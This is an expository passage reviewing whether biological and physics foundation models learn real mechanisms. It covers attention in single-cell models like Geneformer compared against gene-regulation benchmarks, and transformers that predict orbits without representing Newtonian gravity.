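The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* gives an example of this reading. It uses a version of scGPT further trained on gene-silencing data to compare attention in cells with a repressed transcription factor and in control cells, then lists the 20 genes with the largest change. For the factor BHLHE40, it presents the overlap between this list and known targets as a sign of biological consistency. But the overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many known targets a simpler list, such as the 20 most variable genes, would contain.

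### A ranking that ignores which gene was silenced

Kendiukhov ran that kind of comparison on a large scale, mainly with a version of Geneformer that has 18 layers of 18 attention heads. The main dataset covers more than 640,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia cell line, across which 2,024 genes were silenced. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with it and calculated how well the ranking picked out the genes that responded, measured by AUROC. The attention scores came from 2,000 untreated cells, so the model had no access to the outcome. To avoid selecting a layer based on its results in this test, Kendiukhov chose layer 13 in advance because it had matched known regulation best in a separate set of brain cells.

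The table shows the results for K562 and for RPE1, a line of retinal cells. The RPE1 attention scores come from layer 15.

| Score used to rank the genes | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Share of cells in which the gene goes undetected | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average activity of the gene | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Variance of the gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |

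In K562, attention from a model trained on millions of cells did no better than a plain correlation computed from one dataset. Across 280 silenced genes, the difference was well within chance (p = 0.73). The three single-gene scores did much better than either. (Their K562 figures come from a smaller set of 151 silenced genes, on which correlation scored 0.696.)

The single-gene scores contain no information about relations between genes, and they give nearly the same ranking whichever gene is silenced. Suppose silencing A changes genes 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and silencing B changes genes 1, 2 and 4. A fixed ranking from 1 to 10 gets an AUROC of 1 for A and 0.95 for B, although it uses no information about A or B. In real cells, too, some genes seem to respond to almost any disturbance. An attention score can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.7 just by being higher for those genes.

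### Does attention add anything?

Attention could score lower than variance and still contain information that variance lacks. Kendiukhov tested this by fitting a logistic regression to 559,720 pairs of a silenced gene and a possible responder. Its AUROC on held-out silenced genes was 0.895 with only the three single-gene features. Adding attention lowered it by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. The result was much the same when Kendiukhov also held out the responding genes, replaced the regression with decision trees, or used other measures of accuracy.

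A second approach, matching, removes the advantage of the single-gene features before the comparison. For each gene that responded, Kendiukhov selected five that did not respond but had a similar average, variance and detection rate. If attention had scored well only by favouring highly variable genes, it should now do no better than guessing. Attention had an AUROC of 0.609, and correlation had 0.574. Adding attention to the single-gene features still left the AUROC unchanged.

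These two results are hard to reconcile. If the matching worked, single-gene features should be nearly useless in the matched set, and a score of 0.609 should improve on them. This may be because 0.609 is an average over separate silenced genes, whereas the regression appears to pool all the pairs. If one silenced gene has higher attention scores overall than another, pooling could hide a ranking that is accurate for each gene separately. The matching may also have been imperfect. Kendiukhov's conclusion that attention adds nothing is well supported for pooled prediction, but attention could still contain a small amount of information about specific pairs.

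### How 76% and 97% can both be right

Kendiukhov also compared attention with TRRUST, the list of known regulatory links. Attention loses about 76% of its regulatory signal after adjustment in one of these analyses but keeps 97% in another, because the two analyses adjust for different things.

The 76% comes from residualisation, which predicts each attention score from the single-gene features and keeps only what the prediction misses. For attention in layer 13 on K562, the AUROC against TRRUST fell from 0.66 to 0.54, so about three quarters of the margin above 0.5 disappeared. Correlation barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

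The 97% comes from a partial correlation that holds each pair's co-expression fixed. In layer 15, the correlation between attention and whether a pair was listed in TRRUST was 0.363 before this adjustment and 0.353 after it. The match between attention and TRRUST therefore depends little on whether two genes vary together and a lot on each gene's own properties.

The title of Kendiukhov's preprint, which states that attention captures co-expression, is therefore not quite right. In brain data, attention in scGPT and a smaller Geneformer did correlate with co-expression, at 0.31 to 0.42, but this accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Kendiukhov acknowledges in the supplement that single-gene properties are the main confounder. The journal version, published in July 2026 as *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, drops co-expression from its title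 and states instead that attention adds no value over gene-level features.

### Famous genes

The reference list can also inflate the scores. TRRUST records many targets for a few well-studied transcription factors and one or two for most others. A model that gave high attention to every pair involving a well-studied factor would score well against the list without distinguishing that factor's targets from other genes.

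A degree-preserving null model measures this effect by reshuffling the links while keeping each gene's number of links the same. Attention is then scored against the reshuffled lists. On K562, attention had an AUROC of 0.66 against the real list and an average of 0.63 against the reshuffled ones, so most of the apparent match came from how many links each gene has. For correlation on another dataset, the AUROC was 0.76 against the real list and 0.69 against the reshuffled ones.

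Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, reached a similar result by a different route. They split the attention between genes i and j into three parts:

Aᵢⱼ = mᵢ + mⱼ + Rᵢⱼ

Here mᵢ is what gene i contributes to all its pairs, and Rᵢⱼ (not the correlation R) is what remains for the pair i, j. If attention captured which genes regulate which, that information should appear in the remainder. They then tested how well each part separates 715 TRRUST links from other pairs of equally common genes. The single-gene parts reached an AUROC of 0.80, while the remainder was close to chance.

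They also found that the two genes' TRRUST link counts, without any model, separate listed pairs from other pairs almost perfectly. This is partly due to how the test is built, since both genes in a listed pair must have at least one link and many genes in other pairs have none. An AUROC of 0.8 against such a list is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything specific to a pair.

### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

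A head that matches known regulation might still be important to the model. To test this, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they matched TRRUST, switched off the top-ranked heads and recalculated the AUROC for predicting responses to silencing. As a control, Kendiukhov switched off random heads. The table shows how far the AUROC fell from its normal value of 0.704.

| Heads switched off | Best match with TRRUST | Random |
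|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

None of the drops for the best-matching heads was statistically significant, while the drops for 10 and 20 random heads were significant but tiny. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, and the post calls this the most striking finding of the study.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Switching off 50 random heads had no clear effect either, so the drop for 20 may depend on which heads that draw included. The normal value of 0.704 is also the same as the score for attention in layer 13, which suggests that Kendiukhov read the AUROC from that layer's attention weights, not from the model's output. In that case, nothing later in the network could change it. Several other results fit this explanation. Switching off all the heads in layer 14 changed nothing,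 and neither did switching off the feed-forward networks of layers 13 to 15, which run after the attention of layer 13. Switching off the one in layer 8, which runs earlier, lowered the AUROC by 0.005. The best-matching layers, 15 and 16, are also too late to affect layer 13.

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions had an effect. Replacing the attention of the best-matching heads with equal weights shifted the model's output 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that the interventions worked and the model can predict responses without those heads. But the result also shows that the best-matching heads influence the output more than random ones do. A better test would be to switch off the heads and measure how well the model itself predicts the activity of hidden genes, or the response to silencing.

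*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) offers another reason why switching off a few heads might change little: other parts of the network can do the same job.

### Different layers, different relations

Kendiukhov also reports results that favour the models. Attention in different layers matches different kinds of biological relation. The table gives the AUROC against STRING, a database of protein interactions, and against TRRUST.

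| Geneformer layer | Protein interactions | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Correlation, for comparison | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Kendiukhov summarises this as protein interactions in early layers and regulation in late ones. Both trends are statistically significant over the 18 layers, and nobody designed the model to have them. But the match with protein interactions is mostly confined to the first layer, and the match with regulation is already high in the second layer. The regulation column is also based on only 175 known links.

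In layer 15, attention (S) matches the list of regulatory links (G) clearly better than correlation (R) does. For proteins, this outcome was good evidence that a model had learned more than correlations. The same conclusion doesn't follow here, because any score that favours well-studied genes will tend to match the list better. The layers may differ in which genes they favour rather than in which pairs they link. Repeating the degree-preserving test for every layer would help settle this.

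Mixing different kinds of cells can also obscure regulation. When Kendiukhov increased the number of kidney cells given to scGPT from 200 to 1,000, the highest-scoring pairs matched TRRUST less well in all nine runs, although the AUROC rose. To address this, Kendiukhov grouped similar cells, scored the pairs within each group and combined the scores, which improved the match by up to 1.85 times. The benefit was smaller with Geneformer's own attention maps, where the AUROC rose by at most 0.06 in any layer and not at all in the best layer.

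### The second cell type

In RPE1 cells, attention predicted the responses to gene silencing better than correlation did (0.748 against 0.658, across more than 1,100 silenced genes). Taken alone, this would suggest that Geneformer has learned something about regulation that correlations don't capture.

Kendiukhov repeated the other tests and reached the opposite conclusion. Single-gene features alone scored 0.942 in RPE1, and adding attention raised the score by 0.0001. Matching reduced attention's score to 0.568 and correlation's to 0.561, which removed nearly all of attention's lead. Residualisation removed about 88% of attention's match with TRRUST but increased correlation's. Attention seems to do better in RPE1 because it is a better proxy than correlation for variance and average activity.

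Whether attention or correlation scores higher also depends on the experiment. When researchers activated genes in K562 cells instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. In the post, Kendiukhov argues that such reversals show the models have learned more than co-expression. They probably have, but the extra information may concern only single genes, whose variance and average activity also differ between cell types and experiments.

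Even the tie in K562 depends on the analysis. It holds for layer 13, which was fixed in advance. When Kendiukhov used one part of the data to choose a layer and another to test it, the chosen layer was 15, which beat correlation by 0.040. In a separate analysis of how gene choice affects the results, attention led by 0.060 in K562, with a bootstrap interval of 0.040 to 0.080 (from repeatedly resampling the silenced genes). The layer used there isn't stated, so a different layer may explain the discrepancy. In a paired comparison for RPE1, attention was 0.024 behind correlation when the ranking included all 3,309 genes and 0.168 ahead when it included only the 2,000 most variable. A claim that attention beats or ties with correlation therefore means little unless it specifies the layer and the set of genes. The finding that single-gene features do better than both is much more stable.

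### No positive control

The study's main limitation, which Kendiukhov acknowledges, is that it lacks a decisive positive control, a case where a score is known to contain real regulatory links and the tests detect them. Without one, a negative result could mean either that attention contains no information about regulation or that the tests can't detect it.

In one of Kendiukhov's comparisons, on brain data, two programs designed to infer gene networks scored 0.523 and 0.526 against the reference lists, about the same as attention (0.524) and correlation (0.521). Since even these specialised programs did hardly better than guessing, the benchmark may not be able to separate good answers from bad ones.

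Kendiukhov replies that no standard positive control exists for whole genomes and that the tests do respond to differences between scores. Kendiukhov also points to 7 of 18 transcription factors whose known targets scored reliably above chance. But 13 of the 18 had only one or two known targets in the data, and according to the study's overview, the analysis these factors seem to come from used correlation, not attention.

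Zhang and colleagues came closer to a positive control by simulating cells with known regulators. They trained models on 100,000 artificial cells with 40 planted transcription factors, deleted one gene at a time from the input, and measured how far the model's representation of the cell moved. When activity levels carried information about regulation, ranking genes by this distance placed the planted factors higher than ranking them by frequency. When activity levels did not carry that information, ranking by distance did worse than ranking by frequency. Deleting a gene can therefore reveal something about regulation that attention might miss, at least in simulated cells.

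### Predicting genes without knowing the network

The training task may not require much knowledge of regulation. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to predict hidden genes and then tried to imitate them with a simple formula. For gene g in cell c, the prediction is

μ_g + b_g + v_g1 u_c1 + v_g2 u_c2 + v_g3 u_c3

where μ_g is the gene's average in that dataset, b_g is a fixed correction for the gene, the three u's describe the cell as a whole, and the v's say how strongly the gene responds to each of them. No term depends on a specific pair of genes. The formula still reproduced 80% of what the transformers predicted beyond the averages, almost as closely as two separately trained transformers agree with each other.

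The most important of the three numbers was the count of genes detected in the cell, which depends partly on how many molecules the instrument caught. Cell type came next. A model can thus predict a hidden gene fairly well by inferring the cell's type and how thoroughly the instrument measured the cell, both of which are common causes of co-expression.

After the fixed corrections for each gene, the formula's three numbers accounted for 47% of what remained in scGPT's predictions, compared with 76% for the smaller transformers. The unexplained part could include knowledge of regulation. The three numbers also approximated the smaller transformers less well after longer training.

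A similar shared factor may have distorted the attention weights in a graph model of gene activity in blood, described in the ADHD study *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*. The genes with the most attention tended to be those the predictions depended on least, with correlations as low as −0.57. Several of the high-attention genes correlated with markers of many unrelated types of blood cell. The study suggests that attention followed a dominant technical or structural source of variation.

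### Looking beyond attention

A model could store knowledge of regulation somewhere other than in its attention weights. Kendiukhov searched for it in a follow-up, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Kendiukhov catalogued over 107,000 such patterns across the layers of Geneformer and scGPT. They contain a lot of organised biological knowledge but little information about which genes control which.

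Even the positive half of that result needs a baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that random directions in a model's internal activity matched known biological categories at least as often as the patterns from their autoencoders did. Fewer than 5% of the autoencoder patterns reappeared when they trained a second autoencoder on the same model.

A model's performance can also be evidence of what it has learned. According to Kendiukhov's post, Geneformer's developers simulated removing genes and identified a transcription factor in heart muscle cells, then confirmed its role by experiment. scGPT's developers reported that, after further training, their model achieved leading results in predicting the effects of altered genes. *scPRINT*, which presents a model trained on 50 million cells, reports robust predictions of gene networks but describes inferring them as a problem with too few constraints.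 Independent benchmarks cited in the post are less favourable. In one, none of five such models predicted the effects of altered genes better than simple linear methods. Zhang and colleagues add that such models have since shown clearer advantages on measures that account for technical noise.

These results leave open whether the models failed to learn regulation or learned it in a form nobody has extracted. Kendiukhov leans towards the first explanation because of the independent benchmarks. The training data cover only undisturbed cells, so Kendiukhov proposes training on silencing experiments instead. *Identifying biological perturbation targets* (2024) takes a related approach. Its model infers networks from the data and learns to predict from their differences which genes an experimenter altered. It did better than earlier methods on seven single-cell datasets. As with the forecasting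 models, good performance doesn't prove that the inferred networks are correct, but learning what an intervention does at least helps with this task. The main obstacle is that researchers have only tens of thousands of such experiments, compared with tens of millions of undisturbed cells. Kendiukhov considers it an open question whether that many experiments are enough.

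## Can a model predict orbits accurately without representing gravity?

Planetary motion is a more reliable reference than road maps or lists of gene regulators because physicists know the law of gravity. Researchers can use it to simulate as many orbits as they want and calculate the force on every planet at every moment.

### Ellipses and forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this with a force between any two bodies,

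F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's law, but the law also covers cases that an ellipse doesn't, such as how the planet would move if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. The force is the mechanism, and the ellipse is a regularity that it produces.

A model can predict a planet's position accurately without representing gravity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two hypothetical machines that predict where Mars will appear in the sky on a given date. One draws a smooth curve through past sightings. The other calculates where Earth and Mars are on their orbits and converts this into a direction. Both can give good answers without using a force.

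Some data can't show which force is acting. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a body on a circular orbit of radius 1. Gravity, which weakens as 1/r², and a spring-like pull, which grows in proportion to r, would both give the body an acceleration of 1, so its motion would be the same. At a distance of 2, the spring-like pull would be eight times as strong as gravity, but the body never reaches that distance. The studies below avoid this problem by using ellipses of many sizes and shapes. A spring-like pull would put the Sun at the centre of each ellipse instead of at a focus.

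### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's law of gravity, which explains them. A foundation model is trained on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks. Chang explains in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that developers are building such models for biology, physics and robotics, hoping that learning to predict will give the models knowledge of the field that they can use elsewhere.

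The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens from ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The model received the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months and predicted the next ones. Vafa and colleagues divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins. Each bin was a separate token, so predicting a position worked like predicting the next word.

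The transformer predicted orbits well. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, so repeating each planet's last position would already give an R² of about 0.998, measured against the average position on each orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this simple method's, and about 1,000 times smaller for forecasts 100 steps ahead.

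### The inductive bias probe

If an ordinary probe can read several competing descriptions of a system from a model's internal activity, it doesn't show which one the model uses. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the model generalises from a few examples. Any small dataset fits many patterns, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of them. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that happens next. They are the system's state, and a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise according to them. The test has six steps:

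1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its true state, a list of six numbers.
2. Invent a task by choosing random weights and labelling moments with the weighted sum of their six numbers. Label 100 moments this way.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer (train it further) on these 100 examples.
4. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, then have all 100 copies make predictions for the same new moments.
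5. For each pair of new moments, measure how far apart the predictions are across the tasks.
6. Do the same for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compare the two sets of distances.

If the transformer generalises from the state, its predictions for two moments should be similar whenever the oracle's are. This comparison resembles RSA, but it calculates distances from the model's behaviour after adaptation rather than its internal activity. The transformer matched the oracle poorly. It often gave similar predictions for moments with very different states, and different predictions for moments with nearly the same state.

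The oracle had one unfair advantage, since its input included the planet's mass. The simulation left out the pull of planets on each other and on the star, so a planet's mass had no effect on any position the transformer saw. Vafa and colleagues largely removed this advantage in another version, where they trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Such bodies circle a common centre, so the sizes of their orbits determine the ratio of their masses. They also gave the transformer two labelled moments from every test orbit, but it still matched the oracle poorly.

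### Five samples, five formulas

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the original transformer to predict force. They gave it the true force on the planets of our solar system at 1% of the moments, and it predicted the rest poorly. The planets' masses can't explain this failure, because each planet's forces had been scaled to a maximum of 1. An oracle that looked up the two most similar labelled states did well with the same labels.

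To find out what law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula. The program combines variables, constants and operations into many candidate formulas, keeps and modifies the ones that fit best, and favours short ones. Here the variables were the two masses and the distance, and the operations included addition, multiplication, reciprocals, exponentials, sines and cosines.

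They fine-tuned the transformer on force magnitudes from thousands of solar systems and ran the search on five samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, such as cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) or sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five formulas didn't include the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law all five times.

The five formulas show that the transformer's predictions follow no simple law. This is a slightly weaker claim than the one Vafa and colleagues make, which is that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and the same pool of test points. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short formula fits the predictions, the one it returns will depend on which points happen to be in the sample. Getting five different formulas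 therefore doesn't show that the model contains five laws.

In a smaller test, three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, received the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented. Most of their estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

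### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello to investigate what models generalise from, if not the true state. In Othello, two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's pieces. The researchers trained five kinds of network on transcripts of games. Each network's top choice for the next move was legal at least 99% of the time.

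Different boards can allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces of the wrong colour but still allowed the same moves as the true board. The networks had recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves, which was all their training required.

A version of the inductive bias probe supports this. Each invented task labels every board 0 or 1 at random, and the score measures how well the adapted model tells different boards apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs with the same ones. The other four networks showed the same pattern. But 0.46 is well above zero, so the transformer must retain some information about the board beyond which moves are legal.

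It is less clear whether the probe predicts how useful a model will be. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on three new tasks, such as deciding which player has more pieces. They give correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 for accuracy, without a sign. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are negative, mainly because one untrained network has an extreme probe score and low accuracy. When the transformer was trained on game transcripts, its overall score for telling boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62, but its accuracy at deciding who has more pieces rose from 75% to 96%. A low probe score therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned little about the board.

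### Seven thousand unrelated positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure on orbits to representing positions as tokens. Before training, each of the 7,000 bins has a random embedding, so the embeddings of two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

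Liu and colleagues examined the trained model that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had only partly learned where the bins are in space. A linear probe predicted a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of 0.86, but the typical error was still about 11 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, or twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. When they passed a circular orbit through the probe, it came out as four blurred clumps.

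Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't work out a force that depends on distance without an accurate map of space. This is plausible, but the probe tested only the embeddings, and only for a linear relation. The model predicts positions far more precisely than the probe does, so it must represent them accurately in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model could store the map nonlinearly.

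To see when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on simple waves in one dimension, with V bins and D training tokens. The shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2, so keeping the shortfall the same with twice as many bins takes more than twice as much data. Making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped.

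The alternative is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when the model generates a long orbit, each prediction becomes an input for the next, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the input positions during training, so the model learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, the model with continuous coordinates did better than the best model with bins at every dataset size they tried.

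### Two steps or a hundred

Even with continuous coordinates, what the model learned depended on how much of the past it could see. If the time step Δt is short, Newton's mechanics gives a planet's next position from its last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The last term, which contains the acceleration due to gravity, a(t), bends it towards the star. A model given only two positions has to compute this bend, but a model given a hundred could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

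Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths (the number of past positions the model receives) and used linear probes to look for both descriptions. For Newton's description, they probed for the strength of the force and its two components. For Kepler's, they probed for the lengths of the ellipse's axes and for a vector that shows which way the ellipse points and how elongated it is. The table gives the approximate R² for the best layer.

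| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 steps | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, longer contexts made the force harder to read from the model and the ellipse easier to read. They also improved long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this improvement to noise, which affects a curve fitted to many points less than a calculation from two points.

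In the 100-step model, the probe for force leaves about 10% of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the ellipse, so the ellipse describes the model's internal activity far better. If a researcher had probed only for force, the R² of 0.9 would have looked like good evidence that the model had learned gravity. A probe for either description can do fairly well whichever one the model uses, because the two overlap. All the orbits in this experiment have the same star, so the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force, and the planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse. Decoding scores for the maps of cities in language models also mean more when compared with the scores of rival explanations.

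The 100-step model forecasts more accurately than the other model but is less Newtonian, so forecast accuracy doesn't measure how well a model has captured the mechanism. On an undisturbed orbit, continuing the ellipse is a very good way to forecast. The best forecaster may depart from the mechanism because another regularity in the data is easier to use or less sensitive to noise.

### How far the reply goes

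The two-step result comes from an easier problem than the original task. Every star in Liu and colleagues' data has the same mass, while the stars in Vafa and colleagues' data range from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so a two-step model couldn't solve the original task. With a third position, a model could estimate the pull.

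The R² of 0.999 is also less surprising than it seems. Rearranging the formula above gives

a(t) ≈ (r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)) / Δt²

The acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one. A linear probe could therefore recover both components of the acceleration from any accurate model that keeps its inputs available, however the model makes its prediction. This doesn't explain why the probe also recovered the strength of the force, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. The approximation also fails when a planet moves far in one step, and the fastest planets in these data complete an orbit in about 11 steps. An untrained network would be a useful baseline, because the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is one of the inputs.

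The two papers also tested different things. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model adapts to new tasks as Newtonian mechanics would suggest, while Liu and colleagues asked what a probe can read from the model's internal state. A probe may be able to read a quantity that doesn't affect the model's predictions. A researcher could check this by editing the quantity inside the model and seeing whether the predictions change. Liu and colleagues also note that a probe finds only what the researcher already knows to look for.

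The paper and Liu's blog post about it, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, also differ somewhat on what an ellipse-fitting model has achieved. The paper describes the model as a curve-fitter that hasn't discovered the governing mechanism. Liu is more generous, arguing that world models aren't unique. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and a model trained on a single task may find a description that works just as well as the physicist's. To get Newton's description, Liu suggests training on more varied motion, including chaotic systems where no ellipse fits. Another suggestion is to limit some attention heads to the recent past while others keep the full history.

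### Networks designed around forces

Earlier work had recovered laws of force from neural networks, but those networks had much more physics built into their design. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used graph networks to model a few interacting particles. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a "message", a list of numbers. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. This follows the structure of Newtonian mechanics, where the forces on a body from all the others add up. Training also used the true accelerations as its target, so the network didn't have to learn that acceleration was the quantity to explain.

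Even so, the messages matched the forces only under certain conditions. Cranmer and colleagues selected the two message components that varied most and measured how well the true force explained them. The table gives the R² for particles moving in a plane. The penalty in the last column pushes the message values towards zero.

| Force between particles | 100 numbers per message | 2 numbers | 100 numbers with a penalty |
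|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (1/r²) | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

A force in a plane has two components. If each message has only two numbers and the messages add up as forces do, an accurate network's messages almost have to be rotated or stretched versions of the forces. With 100 numbers, the network can spread the same information over many components and mix it with others that don't affect the result. The 0.004 for gravity therefore shows only that the force wasn't in the two components that varied most, not that it was absent. Encouraging short messages doesn't always work, since the penalty failed for charges.

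Cranmer and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the messages and recovered many of the correct laws, including the one for gravity. The formulas could also predict unseen data better than the networks did. Using dark matter simulations, the team trained a network to predict how dense the matter is around each clump, leaving the densest regions out of the training data. The network's average error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the regions it hadn't seen. A formula extracted from the network had a higher error on the training data, 0.081, but a much lower one on the unseen regions, 0.089.

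Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their network computes one force for each pair of bodies and applies it to both in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then divides the total force on each body by a number adjusted during training, which acts as the body's mass because the division follows Newton's second law.

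Symbolic regression on the learned forces returned Newton's formula, which predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others. A body's mass doesn't influence its own path through a given gravitational field, so one can measure it only by its pull on something else. For the same reason, Vafa and colleagues' transformer could not infer the planets' masses.

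Lemos and colleagues state that their result depended on what they had built in. Besides Newton's second and third laws, they supplied distances on a logarithmic scale and randomly rotated the data during training so that no direction in space was special. They also limited the formula search to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. These choices did not specify the inverse-square law or the masses, which the method found from the data. But the network was already built around forces between pairs of bodies, so it only needed to learn the form of those forces.

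*From Kepler to Newton* presents its own assumptions as far more general, and they are, because a transformer with a short context has no forces, masses or pairs of bodies built in. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two steps because they knew that Newton's equation relates the next position to the last two. For an unknown system, a researcher would have to try several context lengths without knowing which description was right. In this case, choosing the most accurate model would have favoured the ellipse.

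Newer work still recovers laws by building structure into the model. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) studies a force that depends on three bodies at once, so it can't be written as a sum of forces between pairs. Lagrangian networks learn an energy-like function and derive the motion from it. After training on simulated trajectories, the network predicted the force with an error of 2.1%, and symbolic regression recovered the correct form, with one constant at 1.016 instead of 1 and another at 2.98 instead of 3. The training again relied on some knowledge of the answer, since it gave extra weight to moments when the bodies were close together and the force was strong.

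### Other results from 2026

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained without labels on positions and velocities from simulated orbits. The frequencies of the patterns inside the model depended on orbit size with an exponent of −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. The paper uses this match to test whether the model has captured a physically meaningful regularity, and it has. But that regularity can be found in the data by measuring the size and period of each orbit, as Kepler did without knowing the force. A model that forecasts repeating motion well will normally contain the right frequencies, so the match isn't evidence that it represents gravity.

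The gap between what a model represents and how it predicts also appears outside astronomy. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied models that control simple simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. Such a model turns its observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. The researchers checked whether the predicted state matches the one the model forms when it observes the actual outcome. In one demonstration, they added errors only to the predicted changes. A probe could still read the true state perfectly, but the model predicted its internal states less accurately and controlled the cart less well.

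Good control didn't guarantee good internal predictions either. A model called TD-MPC2 was trained on 30 tasks, and the reward it earned had no clear correlation with the accuracy of its internal predictions (−0.11). In versions trained on images, the internal predictions for the cart and for a pendulum were almost useless. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the internal predictions alone, performance on these two tasks dropped sharply because the removed parts had been making up for the poor predictions.

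Some transformers do seem to follow a physical law. *LAWFUL* (2026) examines one that produces spectrograms (charts of frequency over time) of moving bodies. The frequency shift in its output stayed proportional to speed, as the Doppler relation requires, even when the bodies moved faster or slower than those in its training data. The test covers one simple law and only uniform changes of speed. A research summary from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on oscillating systems that internally computes the matrix exponential, a standard tool for calculating such motion. The evidence for this includes causal tests as well as correlations, so it is stronger than a high decoding score alone.

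## What further tests would show that a model uses a real mechanism?

Even unlimited passive recordings can't answer some questions about a system, whatever model a researcher trains on them. Any test of whether a model uses a mechanism has to account for that limit.

### Four plants with the same correlations

In the four-sensor plant, the pump setting X drives the pressure Y, which drives the branch flows Z and W. Now suppose that an automatic controller sets the pump according to the pressure, so that Y drives all three of the others:

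X = 0.8 Y + noise
Z = 0.8 Y + noise
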